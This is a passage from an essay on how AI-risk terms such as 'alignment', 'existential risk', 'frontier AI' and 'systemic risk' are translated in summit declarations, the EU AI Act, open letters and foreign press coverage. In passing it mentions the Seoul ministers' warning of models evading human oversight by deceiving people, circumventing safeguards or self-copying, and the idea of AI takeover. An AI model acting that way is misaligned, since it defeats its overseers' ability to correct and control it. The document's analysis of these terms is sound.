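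The Italian newsletter Make It Digital quoted Suleyman's essay at more length, although it suspected him of marketing. Its *Superintelligente e umanista* argued that humanism was a way for Microsoft to stand out from its competitors, but gave his central demand in full, as *contenzione* and *allineamento*. *Allineamento* is the expected literal translation of "alignment". *Contenzione* is a stranger choice for "containment", since Italians mostly use it for the physical restraint of patients and usually call containing a danger *contenimento*.

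### Translations outside the syndicate

Magazines and political archives also translate essays on AI risk, and some add commentary. In May 2026 Le Grand Continent, a French journal of geopolitics, published an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who expects superintelligence to be uncontrollable. Storchan (2026) introduced and annotated it. The headline quotes Yampolskiy as saying that we are creating something able to replace us, *voire de nous détruire* (or even destroy us). In an annotated translation, the translator can keep a difficult term and leave the explanation to the notes, which daily newspapers rarely have room for.

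The Swedish site Marxistarkiv carries a translation of an essay on human survival and AI by the American journalist Garrison Lovely, from the socialist magazine Jacobin. In the essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton says that biological extinction is not the point, and the translator renders "extinction" as *utrotning*. This noun comes from a verb meaning "to exterminate", whereas *utdöende* means "dying out". Swedes also use *utrotning* for endangered species, so the translation isn't wrong, but unlike "extinction" it hints that someone or something is doing the killing.

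### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares's 2014 research agenda helped establish the term "alignment". They argue that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop its development.

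*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) has different subtitles in the United States and Britain. The American subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", states its claim as fact, while the current British one, "The Case Against Superintelligent AI", presents it as an argument. An older page about Yudkowsky from the British publisher gives a third subtitle, "The Threat to Humanity of Superintelligent AI".

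Foreign publishers change more, because they normally choose their own titles. The English subtitle of Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* includes the phrase "the Twenty-First Century's Greatest Dilemma". The Italian edition, *L'onda che verrà* (the wave that will come), has a subtitle about artificial intelligence and power that does not mention a dilemma.

Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is tricky to translate even though it contains no technical terms. Readers can't tell what "it" refers to until they learn what the book is about. In Spanish, a translator thinking of *la inteligencia artificial* will use the feminine pronoun *la*, while *lo* would keep the reference unclear. "Everyone dies" is in the present tense, so it reads like a law of nature. The future tense would sound natural in many languages, but it would make the phrase read as a prediction.

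Several translations of the book were under way before the English edition appeared. MIRI was also looking for people to translate a companion website of 150,000 to 300,000 words, and it listed eight languages: Italian, European Spanish, Dutch, Korean, Mandarin, Vietnamese, Russian and Bulgarian. Publishers had not yet planned a French edition. MIRI wanted a professional translator and a second reader for each language, and it refused to rely on software alone because its staff couldn't vouch for hundreds of pages they couldn't read. It also had a commercial reason to hurry, because foreign publishers would not print links to an English website, so the book would have no links in languages without a translated site.

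The foreign publisher hired the book's translator and MIRI found the website's, so the two translators could choose different words for the same idea. Readers who followed a link from a chapter to the website might then find a different term there.

The book's chapter titles are probably more useful to reviewers than any glossary. One, "Grown, not crafted", is about how companies make AI models, and another, "You don't get what you train for", comes close to defining the alignment problem. A reviewer in any language can translate such a phrase without using the term "alignment". Apparently nobody has studied how reviewers outside the English-speaking world explained the book, so it is unknown whether they did this.

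### Open letters

An open letter must keep its meaning in translation to have an effect abroad, and short letters have the best chance of doing so. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparing the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement avoids the term "existential risk" and leaves out the half of Bostrom's concept that is harder to explain, the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

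Because the statement is a single sentence, even opponents can quote it in full. Dhanya Sridhar, a computer scientist in Montreal, did so before arguing that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract people from more pressing harms. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) also quoted the whole sentence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament.

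The "from" in the statement's phrase "risk of extinction from AI" can become ambiguous in Spanish. A page on press coverage of the statement at UNAM, Mexico's national university, is headlined *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción' de la inteligencia artificial*. This can mean that AI poses a risk of extinction or that AI itself is at risk of it, though few readers will stay confused for long. French *de* is ambiguous in the same way, but writers can use *lié à* (linked to) instead. German writers can use *durch* (by).

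The wording gets looser when people describe the statement without quoting it, and a signed column's own wording can change when someone summarises it. UNAM's Spanish summary of *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (Morozov, 2023), a New York Times opinion piece, says that more than 350 executives and researchers had warned of *riesgos existenciales*, though the change from "extinction" may have been Morozov's own. The university's summary of another New York Times column, *A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us* (Wallace Wells), begins with *riesgos existenciales* and goes on to *pánico existencial*, which is a feeling people have about their place in the world.

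Later accounts can also merge the two open letters of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter, published in March, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The extinction statement, published in May, did not ask for a pause, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. A French text by the ethics foundation Globethics (2026) combines the two when it describes a *manifeste* in which leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies called for a six-month *moratoire*. It also dates the *manifeste* to "four years ago", when both letters were three years old.

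The superintelligence statement of 22 October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute also organised, makes a more complicated demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Bengio (2025) paraphrased the second condition the same day as the public having "a much stronger say".

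Translators have more decisions to make here than with the extinction statement. *Interdiction* in French and *prohibición* in Spanish are accurate, but they can sound permanent if a headline leaves out the conditions. *Moratoire* and *moratoria* suggest a temporary halt, so readers may confuse the proposal with the March 2023 letter. "Safely" becomes *segura* in Spanish, which could equally mean "secure". "Buy-in" has no neat equivalent in either language, so the translator has to decide whether the text calls for public support for the project or only public consent.

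The Spanish wording of the extinction statement at UNAM comes from press coverage, not from the organisers. No study seems to have compared newspapers' translations of either text with the organisers' own. A researcher would need the date of each version, because reporters could not have used an official translation published after they filed.

### Groups that supply the words

Although Bengio grew up speaking French, the French version of his website has the summary of his *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) in English. The date and the link to the full text are in French, but the page doesn't give French journalists a translation of "loss of control to rogue AIs".

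Campaigners and volunteers fill some of these gaps. Pause IA, the French branch of a movement that wants to halt the development of the most powerful models, published *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, a ranking of scientists by their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. It keeps the English slang "p(doom)" but translates nearly everything else. It describes Jan Leike as the former head of OpenAI's *département de l'alignement*. For the Alignment Research Center, Pause IA added *[des IA]* (of AIs) in brackets after *alignement*, presumably because the French word on its own suggests things arranged in a line.

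The ranking also refers to the American Center for AI Safety as the *Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA*, which is the full name of CeSIA, a separate organisation in Paris. CeSIA co-organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter of September 2025 that asked governments to agree on limits no AI system should cross. The letter's title is easy to translate, since French politicians already talk about *lignes rouges* and Spanish ones about *líneas rojas*.

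Other vocabulary comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long supported work on AI risk. *Pourquoi les risques S sont les pires risques existentiels*, a French translation of a talk (Daniel, 2017), uses *risque existentiel* and renders "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on a vast scale, as *risques S*, which keeps the initial because *souffrance* also begins with an s. Center for AI Safety's *Riesgos Catastróficos de la IA #5* (2023), translated by Jay Muñoz for a project that makes the movement's writing available to Spanish speakers, renders "rogue AIs" as *IA rebelde*. The Spanish adds a motive, because *rebelde* implies deliberate defiance, whereas a rogue AI might simply have been built with the wrong goal.

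Some groups use a different term. In an essay for a Spanish-language risk organisation, Moreno Casares used *riesgos catastróficos globales* (global catastrophic risks), which is broader than existential risk because it includes disasters from which humanity could recover. It is also easier to defend to a sceptical editor.

It is unknown how much of this wording reaches newspapers. Apparently no study has traced a phrase from Pause IA or CeSIA to the French press. AFP's two reports of September 2026 did not use *alignement*, although campaigners had been using it, but two articles from one agency are weak evidence. Finding *alignement* or *risque existentiel* in a newspaper would also prove little, since any French journalist could translate the English terms that way independently. A less predictable choice, such as *IA rebelde*, would be easier to trace, especially if it appeared in an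 article that quoted the group using it.

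## Summit declarations and laws as sources of official wording

Governments' wording is easier to trace than campaigners' because governments date what they sign and often publish it in several languages. This also makes the wording convenient for newspapers. A reporter who writes that 28 countries agreed to study "frontier AI" can quote the term without defending it, because the governments chose it, and a busy reporter may not explain it either.

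When a ministry publishes its own translation of a summit declaration, newspaper language desks can copy the official term instead of inventing one. For EU law, they can consult IATE, the EU institutions' public terminology database, which covers the union's 24 official languages.

But diplomats look for wording that dozens of delegations can accept, lawyers look for wording that a court can apply, and neither group writes for news readers.

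### Four summits

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain held the next in Seoul in May 2024, and France and India held one in Paris in February 2025. India held its own in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Bletchley meeting was called a "Safety Summit", the Paris meeting an "Action Summit" and the New Delhi meeting an "Impact Summit".

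Each summit produced at least one text in English. The Bletchley text is the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In Seoul, leaders agreed a declaration with an annex on safety science, and ministers agreed a longer statement the next day. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three texts. The Paris text is the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The New Delhi text is available from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

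The table counts five terms in the body of each text, including subheadings but not the title.

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul, leaders 2024 | Seoul, annex 2024 | Seoul, ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "frontier" | 8 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 | 8 | 14 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "loss of control" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
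| "alignment" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Safety" appeared most often in Seoul, with 43 uses across three documents, including one in "social safety nets". It appeared four times in Paris, once in the name of the Bletchley summit. The New Delhi declaration doesn't contain "safety", "safe" or "risk", although it is longer than the Seoul leaders' declaration. The closest it comes to the subject is a passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the signatories said that understanding "the potential security aspects" remained important.

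None of the texts mentions extinction or existential risk. The strongest wording is in the Bletchley Declaration, where governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also put "frontier" in quotation marks on first use, defined it, and then used it as an ordinary word.

Word counts can miss an idea that the drafters expressed in other words. The ministers in Seoul never wrote "loss of control", but they warned of models that might "evade human oversight" by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. This is a fuller account than Bletchley's "issues of control". The ministers also mentioned "misalignment", which the table leaves out because it counts only the exact word. The only AI risks that the Paris signatories promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read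 and see.

The hosts' priorities probably account for much of the decline. France wanted to discuss public-interest AI, jobs and energy, and India wanted wider access to the technology. The number of signatories also grew, from 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley to 89 entries on the New Delhi list, including Iran, Israel, Russia, China and the United States. A text that all of them can endorse is unlikely to contain much that is contentious. Four summits are too few to separate the two explanations. Either way, reporters could quote an official sentence about frontier AI or alignment in November 2023, but the latest declaration in February 2026 had none.

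### The declarations in French and Japanese

The French version of the Paris summit declaration, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), ends with a note that it is translated from English, even though the French president's office issued it. Canada made its own French translation, which the prime minister's office released through the newswire CNW as *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025).

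| English | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| "safe, secure and trustworthy" | *sûre, sécurisée et digne de confiance* | *sûre, sécuritaire et digne de confiance* |
| "AI safety" | *sécurité de l'IA* | *sécurité de l'IA* |
| "open AI models" | *modèles d'IA ouverts* | *modèles d'IA de source ouverte* (open-source) |
| "We commend the role" of the earlier summits | *Nous soulignons* (we underline) | *Nous saluons* (we salute) |
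| to "align" governance efforts | *harmoniser* | *harmoniser* |

Both translators used different adjectives for "safe" and "secure" in this list, but in another paragraph the Canadian translator wrote only *sûre* and left out "secure". Both translated the noun "safety" as *sécurité*, which is also the usual French word for "security". When a newspaper quotes either text on *la sécurité de l'IA*, its readers can't tell from the phrase that the summits were about something other than protection from hackers.

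Canada's "open-source" is narrower than "open", which companies also use for models that anyone can download but whose training data and code remain secret. The French president's office used cooler wording than the English text for the Bletchley and Seoul summits, underlining their role rather than commending it. These differences are small, but they show that two governments translating the same text into the same language don't automatically choose the same official wording.

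Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an official Japanese version of the Seoul leaders' declaration and annex, *安全、革新的で包摂的なＡＩのためのソウル宣言* (2024), labelled "provisional translation". The ministry translated frontier AI as *saisentan AI* (cutting-edge AI), which sounds more like praise than a warning. AI safety became *AI anzensei*, with an ordinary Japanese word for safety, but the AI safety institutes kept their English name in Japanese spelling, so Japanese readers see unrelated words for the research field and the institutes that work on it.

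The ministry also translated "research security practices" as research *anzensei*. Research security usually means protecting scientific work from theft and foreign interference, so in this one place the translation changed "security" to "safety".

A different part of the government, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, published the ministers' statement as *安全、革新的で包摂的なAIの発展のためのソウル閣僚声明* (2024). It translates "security" in the English phrase "safety and security" as *anshin*, a feeling of reassurance, in some paragraphs and as the loanword *sekyuriti* in others. *Anshin* reads naturally because it often follows the word for safety in Japanese official prose, but a system can reassure people without being secure.

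In Japanese, "misuse or misalignment" became *goyō* or *zure*. *Zure* is an everyday word for a gap or for things being slightly out of line, so readers are unlikely to guess that it names a research problem. *Goyō* suggests using something incorrectly, but the ministers were also worried about people using AI to make weapons, and Japanese has a separate word, *akuyō*, for that kind of use.

### Recital 110 of the EU AI Act

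Five weeks after the Bletchley summit, EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act, the union's main law on artificial intelligence. The governments at Bletchley had said that risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase appears unchanged in the Act, where EU lawmakers attributed it to unnamed "international approaches" (European Commission, *Recital 110*).

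The EU's AI Act uses the word "alignment" in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Judges use recitals to interpret the law, but recitals don't create duties of their own. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include "alignment", so the word enters European law without a fixed meaning.

The phrase is difficult to interpret even in English. The drafters distinguished intentional "misuse" from unintended "issues of control", but "human intent" could mean the intent of the person typing, the company that built the model, or humanity in general.

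Translating it into five of the EU's larger languages raises different problems:

- French has *alignement* ready, but *contrôle* often means an inspection, so a problem of *contrôle* can sound like a failure to check something.
- German has the same trouble with *Kontrolle*. It also lacks an everyday cognate for "alignment", which leaves a choice between a native word such as *Ausrichtung* (orientation) and the English loanword.
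- Italian has *allineamento*, familiar from car wheels and from politicians who fall in with a party line.
- Spanish has *alineación*, which football fans know as the team sheet. A translator also has to place the adjective for "unintended" with care, because at the end of a long phrase it can seem to describe the human intent.
- Portuguese has *alinhamento*, and the European and Brazilian varieties spell "control" differently (*controlo* and *controle*), so a Brazilian newspaper that quotes the EU text has to decide whether to change it.

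The Council of the EU (2024) issued the adopted law in French, German and Italian as well as English, and all 24 language versions have equal legal force. The French recital is therefore an original, unlike the French text of the Paris statement, and a newspaper in Milan can quote the Italian recital as the law itself. If two versions diverge, the EU's Court of Justice compares them and considers the law's purpose.

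The English version also has an error. Its passage on cyberattacks describes how vulnerability discovery can be enabled, but the phrase "the ways in vulnerability discovery" is missing a "which" after "in". Translators into 23 languages had to work out the intended wording.

In the rest of the recital, the lawmakers listed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. All of these also appear in writing on existential risk. However, the worst outcome the lawmakers described was a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Bostrom would have called that disaster local, however terrible, because it falls far short of threatening the human species.

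### How "systemic risk" became a legal term

In recital 110, the EU calls the whole group of dangers "systemic risk", a term borrowed from finance. Bankers and regulators use it for the danger that one failure will bring down others, as happened after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. The EU then set up a European Systemic Risk Board to watch for such dangers. In 2022 the EU extended the term beyond finance in the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections.

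The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act concentrated on uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and lawmakers needed a category for models with thousands of possible uses. They settled on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

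The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is very close to the definition of frontier AI at the British government's Bletchley summit. Governments at the summit wrote of models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and the Act requires capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The Act uses this test to identify models with "systemic risk", a term also used in banking.

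Newspapers can easily translate "systemic risk" because most European languages already had a version of it, such as *risque systémique* in French or *rischio sistemico* in Italian, but readers may mistakenly think they understand it. The legal definition covers risks to health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which includes disinformation as well as weapons. Readers can't tell from a headline about a model with systemic risk which of these a company is worried about, and few will think of extinction.

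"Loss of control" eventually appeared in an official EU document. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. It requires makers of the most capable models to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Journalists can now cite an official definition, but it appears in a voluntary code accompanying a law rather than in a declaration that presidents signed publicly.

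### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific report, chaired by Bengio, on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Leaders called it the International AI Safety Report, and a day later ministers in Seoul called it the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The Japanese ministries translated both names faithfully, so Japan had two official titles for the report before the first full edition appeared.

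Reports of this kind can explain terms that diplomats leave undefined, but their official translations can be much shorter. The UK Government's Spanish version of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* is an executive summary of the interim version, without the long discussion.

Its translator generally chose plain Spanish. The report's subject is general-purpose AI, *IA de uso general*, which is easier to translate than "frontier AI" and means the same in Madrid as in Lima. The summary attributes experts' disagreements to different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those measures will work and how fast the technology will advance. Some expect progress to slow, while others think it could, or probably will, continue at *una velocidad vertiginosa* (a dizzying speed).

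That is more informative about the dispute than anything in the declarations, but it is harder to turn into a headline, because it describes a disagreement and headline writers usually want a warning. Apparently no study has measured how often newspapers outside the English-speaking world quote the translated summaries.

### Extinction in Strasbourg

Ursula von der Leyen read the extinction statement to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, in her annual State of the Union address. The Center for AI Safety, an American campaign group, had published it less than four months earlier. Parliament's interpreters made the one-sentence statement available in all the EU's official languages, including Finnish and Maltese.

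The address also meant that a reporter in Lisbon who might have hesitated to lead with a statement from a Californian non-profit could now attribute it to the head of the European Commission. Von der Leyen was quoting other people's warning, but a short news item can easily present it as her own prediction.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, take von der Leyen's speech as evidence that stories of catastrophic AI are already shaping policy and creating "political lock-in effects". They believe that such stories draw attention away from existing harms. The speech was the EU's most prominent of the year, and it certainly put the extinction statement in front of a large political audience. The texts that followed give less support to the claim that the idea took hold in policy. The Bletchley declaration, which the EU signed seven weeks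 later, does not use the word "extinction", and its strongest word is "catastrophic". Recital 110 of the AI Act does not use the word either, and the largest harm it describes is to a city.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

On 29 September 2026 a US executive order directed federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). It did change the meaning of the new name, which now covers a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms as well as the machine in Bostrom's example that turns the solar system into a calculating device.

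In English, the capital letters and the space between the words suggest that "Super Intelligence" is an official label. Both are easy to lose in translation. German writes compounds as one word and capitalizes every noun, so *Superintelligenz* looks the same whether or not it is the official label. Spanish normally writes *superinteligencia* in lower case, and Arabic, Chinese and Japanese have no capital letters. Readers of a literal translation would conclude that Washington had made rules for machines far cleverer than people, or even that such machines were already in government offices.

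A newspaper can avoid this by writing "AI" and ignoring the order, or by quoting the English phrase and explaining it as, for example, "the Trump administration's name for artificial intelligence". Reuters still used the old name in the December headline *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The order is little more than two months old, and no study seems to have compared how foreign newspapers translated the term or how many warned readers about its new meaning.

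The warning matters because the older sense is still in use. The October 2025 open letter calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Someone who learned the word from the White House could reasonably take this as a demand to ban all AI.

### What the newspapers took

If official wording reaches the press, it should appear in reports published within days of a summit. A handful of articles show where some of the words came from, but are too few to establish how often this happens.

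News reports on Bletchley often took their wording from the press release, in which the UK Government (2023) explained frontier AI as "systems where we face the most urgent and dangerous risks". The declaration defines the term by comparing models' capabilities, but anyone who relied on the release would have understood "frontier" to mean "most dangerous".

The Spanish trade site ESMARTCITY (2023) reported on 6 November that the signatories had reached an understanding about *modelos fronterizos de IA*. *Fronterizo* is the adjective for border towns and border disputes, so the literal translation is rather odd, and the opening paragraphs do not explain it. The site also wrote that AI should develop *en beneficio de la comunidad global*. The English phrase, "for the benefit of the global community", is in the release's key sentence but not in the declaration. The British aerospace and defence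 trade body ADS reproduced that sentence in *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*. The Spanish writer had evidently worked from the release or a copy of it.

In Quebec, Pieuvre avoided the problem of *sécurité* by calling the meeting a British summit *sur les risques* (on the risks) of artificial intelligence and leaving "AI Safety Summit" in English further down. The article opened with the question of whether the governments had merely postponed any decisions. Its first quotation came from a journalist at the British magazine *New Scientist*, and with this independent source the writer needed the official phrases less.

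The day after the Seoul declaration, Yang (2024), in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*, wrote in China Daily that leaders were promoting the "safe, innovative, and inclusive use" of AI. China hadn't signed the declaration, but its main English-language newspaper repeated the wording of the title almost exactly. After the Paris summit, a report by the Indian agency ANI, published in Business Standard (2025), copied a sentence from the statement about the diversity of the AI ecosystem. It also said the summit had a "focus on safety, and security", although the statement is mainly about access, jobs and energy.

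The New Delhi reports are the most alike. On 21 February 2026, India's state radio, in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), described a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and the good of society. IANS's *88 countries, international organisations endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) and LatestLY (2026) use the same phrase, which does not appear in the declaration. The wording matches even though the radio service reported that the summit ended on Friday and IANS reported that it ended on Saturday. LatestLY attributed the phrase to "the release", while the other two presented it as a description of what the countries had signed.

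## Translating "alignment"

The reporters in New Delhi had an official phrase to copy, but they would have found little help with "alignment". The New Delhi declaration does not use the word, and recital 110 of the EU's AI Act uses it without defining it. A journalist translating the word must first work out what it means, and people who use it in English disagree about that.

### What the English word covers

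Alignment literally describes position, as when the spines of books on a shelf form a straight line. English speakers had applied the word to other things long before AI. *Alignment*, a July 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, mentions the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which a character's alignment is its moral outlook. A tyrant, for example, can be both lawful and evil. In the comments, one reader associated the word with new tyres, and another remembered a manager who had answered a concern with "I am totally aligned with you".

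Another commenter recalled that Yudkowsky used to speak of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI, but people took those words in their ordinary sense and got confused, so he later switched to "aligned". If that is right, "alignment" appealed partly because it suggested so little, which makes it hard to translate.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) starts from the fact that alignment is a relation between two things. Anyone who calls an AI system aligned should therefore be able to say which part or aspect of the system they mean and what it is aligned with, but researchers differ on both.

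For many engineers, a system is aligned if it reliably does the task people give it. Jha and colleagues call this standard "task reliability", and a chatbot that invents a court case fails it. Other researchers look at a system's effects on society, or its "social judiciousness". A video site's recommendation program may collect clicks exactly as its designers wanted and still be misaligned, because it addicts or divides its viewers. A third meaning, "takeover avoidance", concerns future machines that are cleverer than people, might pursue harmful goals and would have reason to hide them. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in research on takeovers, around 2016, and other researchers picked it up later.

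These aims can conflict. Training a model to invent fewer facts makes its answers more reliable and reduces the misinformation it spreads. Researchers who worry about an AI takeover may still object, because the training also makes the model more competent.

An English writer can use "alignment" without specifying which meaning they intend, and so can a translator whose language has a similar noun. Someone who paraphrases the word has to choose a meaning, such as "works as it should", "is good for society" or "won't turn against us". All three are defensible, but each would lead to a different article.

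*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also notes that some definitions in the field are incompatible. It describes what researchers do in practice modestly, as trying to ensure "that AI behaves as intended". Definitions often mention an AI's goals and values too, but scientists still largely don't know which goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

### Pachocki's sentence abroad

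On 6 September 2026, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes its central admission, that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on responsibly scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Several countries' media picked up the essay within three days, so it is a good test of how they handle the word "alignment".

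The French geopolitics journal Le Grand Continent published a translation on 8 September, Puel's *Une intelligence surnaturelle est arrivée sur terre* (2026). In the introduction, the author, Pachocki, says that no laboratory has solved *le problème de l'adaptabilité*, the problem of adaptability. The journal's Spanish edition published Puel's *Una inteligencia sobrenatural ha llegado a la Tierra* (2026) a day later, where the problem is *la adaptabilidad*. Both introductions misspell Pachocki's name as "Jacob Pachuki", so the Spanish one probably comes from the French.

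Because adaptability is a virtue in most products, a reader might conclude that the laboratories were worried about AI being too rigid, which is nearly the opposite of Pachocki's concern. The translated sentence also omits "monitoring" and "for much longer". Without the second phrase, the companies have no more time at full speed in the French and Spanish versions, although Pachocki allowed them a little in English.

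In both languages, the line under the headline conveys the idea much better, stating that no laboratory can guarantee that AI will remain compatible with human values. The paraphrase is loose, but readers who stopped there understood more than those who read on to the supposed technical term.

The German newsletter AInauten News left the word untranslated in *An Alien Mind* (2026). According to its German headline, the chief scientist sees *Alignment* as unsolved. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng) used an established native term, 对齐 (*duìqí*), in *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026).

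### Ten languages

French has the equivalent noun *alignement*, but journalists still use it cautiously. On 26 October the local Toulouse news site Toulouse7 published a video under the headline *c'est quoi « l'alignement » ?* (what is "alignment"?). *Intelligence artificielle* (Toulouse7, 2026) also keeps the quotation marks in the text, and explains that the subject had caused controversy after the *agissements* (dubious doings) of some of OpenAI's systems.

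People who write for specialists had already dropped the quotation marks. In a call for proposals, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2025) wrote of *systèmes d'IA désalignés* (misaligned AI systems). A French site for programmers translated the headline of an English post by Goedecke as *Les partenariats entre l'homme et l'IA visent l'alignement, pas la capacité*, with no quotation marks around *alignement*. French managers also use *alignement* to mean getting teams to follow a strategy. Jean-Baptiste (2025) builds on this overlap in *Pourquoi l'alignement des intelligences artificielles (IA)*, comparing misaligned machines with companies whose staff, strategies and values conflict.

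In Mexico, El Economista's *¿Qué es la alineación de la inteligencia artificial?* (2026) is a ten-minute explainer on the Spanish noun *alineación*. In *Aligned, but with whom?* (2026), the Dutch blogger Koenfucius translated his own English essay and chose *afgestemd* for "aligned", a word Dutch people use for a radio tuned to a station. The Dutch word implies that one thing adjusts to another, so it makes clearer than "aligned" that the machine is the one that should adapt.

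An empty cell means the table has no dated press example for that language. The terms in those rows come from specialist or informal writing, and newspapers may use different ones.

| Language | Term | Literal or everyday meaning | Type | Press example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | *alignement* | standing in a line; following someone's policy | calque | Toulouse7, 26 October 2026 |
| German | *Alignment* | none for most readers | loanword | AInauten News, 6 September 2026 (newsletter) |
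| Spanish | *alineación* | lining up; a football team sheet | calque | El Economista, 25 September 2026 |
| Portuguese | *alinhamento* | lining up, as of wheels | calque | BBC News Brasil, 15 September 2026 |
| Dutch | *afstemming* | tuning, coordination | loose calque | |
| Russian | выравнивание (*vyravnivanie*) | levelling, evening out | calque | |
| Arabic | مواءمة (*muwā'ama*) | harmonising, making compatible | loose calque | |
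| Chinese | 对齐 (*duìqí*) | lining up text or objects | calque | 凤凰网, 7 September 2026 |
| Japanese | アラインメント (*arainmento*) | none for most readers | loanword | |
| Korean | 정렬 (*jeongnyeol*) | lining up; sorting data | calque | |

Several of the native words already have other meanings. Korean programmers use *jeongnyeol* for sorting, such as putting a list into alphabetical order, so the term may mislead readers who know a little about computers more easily than those who know nothing about them. The Russian *vyravnivanie* can refer to levelling a building site. The German *Ausrichtung* also means hosting an event, which may be one reason German writers keep the English term.

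### Chinese: 对齐

Chinese speakers know 对齐 from word processors, where it is the menu term for lining up text on the left or right. The first character means to face or match, and the second means even or level. Office workers also use the word for getting colleagues to agree on a plan, and staff at technology companies make fun of it as a buzzword. Party and state texts also use it for AI.

This translation is short, works as either a verb or a noun, and keeps the spatial metaphor. But the metaphor may lead a newcomer to think of alignment as a matter of precision. Text is aligned to a visible margin, and software can measure exactly whether a line is out of place. People's intentions provide no such clear reference, so much of the difficulty is in deciding what an AI should be aligned with.

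The AI news outlet Xinzhiyuan explained alignment without the metaphor in its article on Pachocki. It defined alignment as getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, and separated two kinds (凤凰网). 目标对齐 (goal alignment) concerns whether the AI is carrying out your instructions. 价值对齐 (value alignment) concerns whether it will keep to a moral minimum on its own when its goal is vague, someone is deceiving it, or even lives are at stake. Pachocki wants value alignment, and expects an aligned AI to act with honesty, integrity and love for humanity. The distinction is his own, as Park (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist Says No Lab Has Solved Alignment*.

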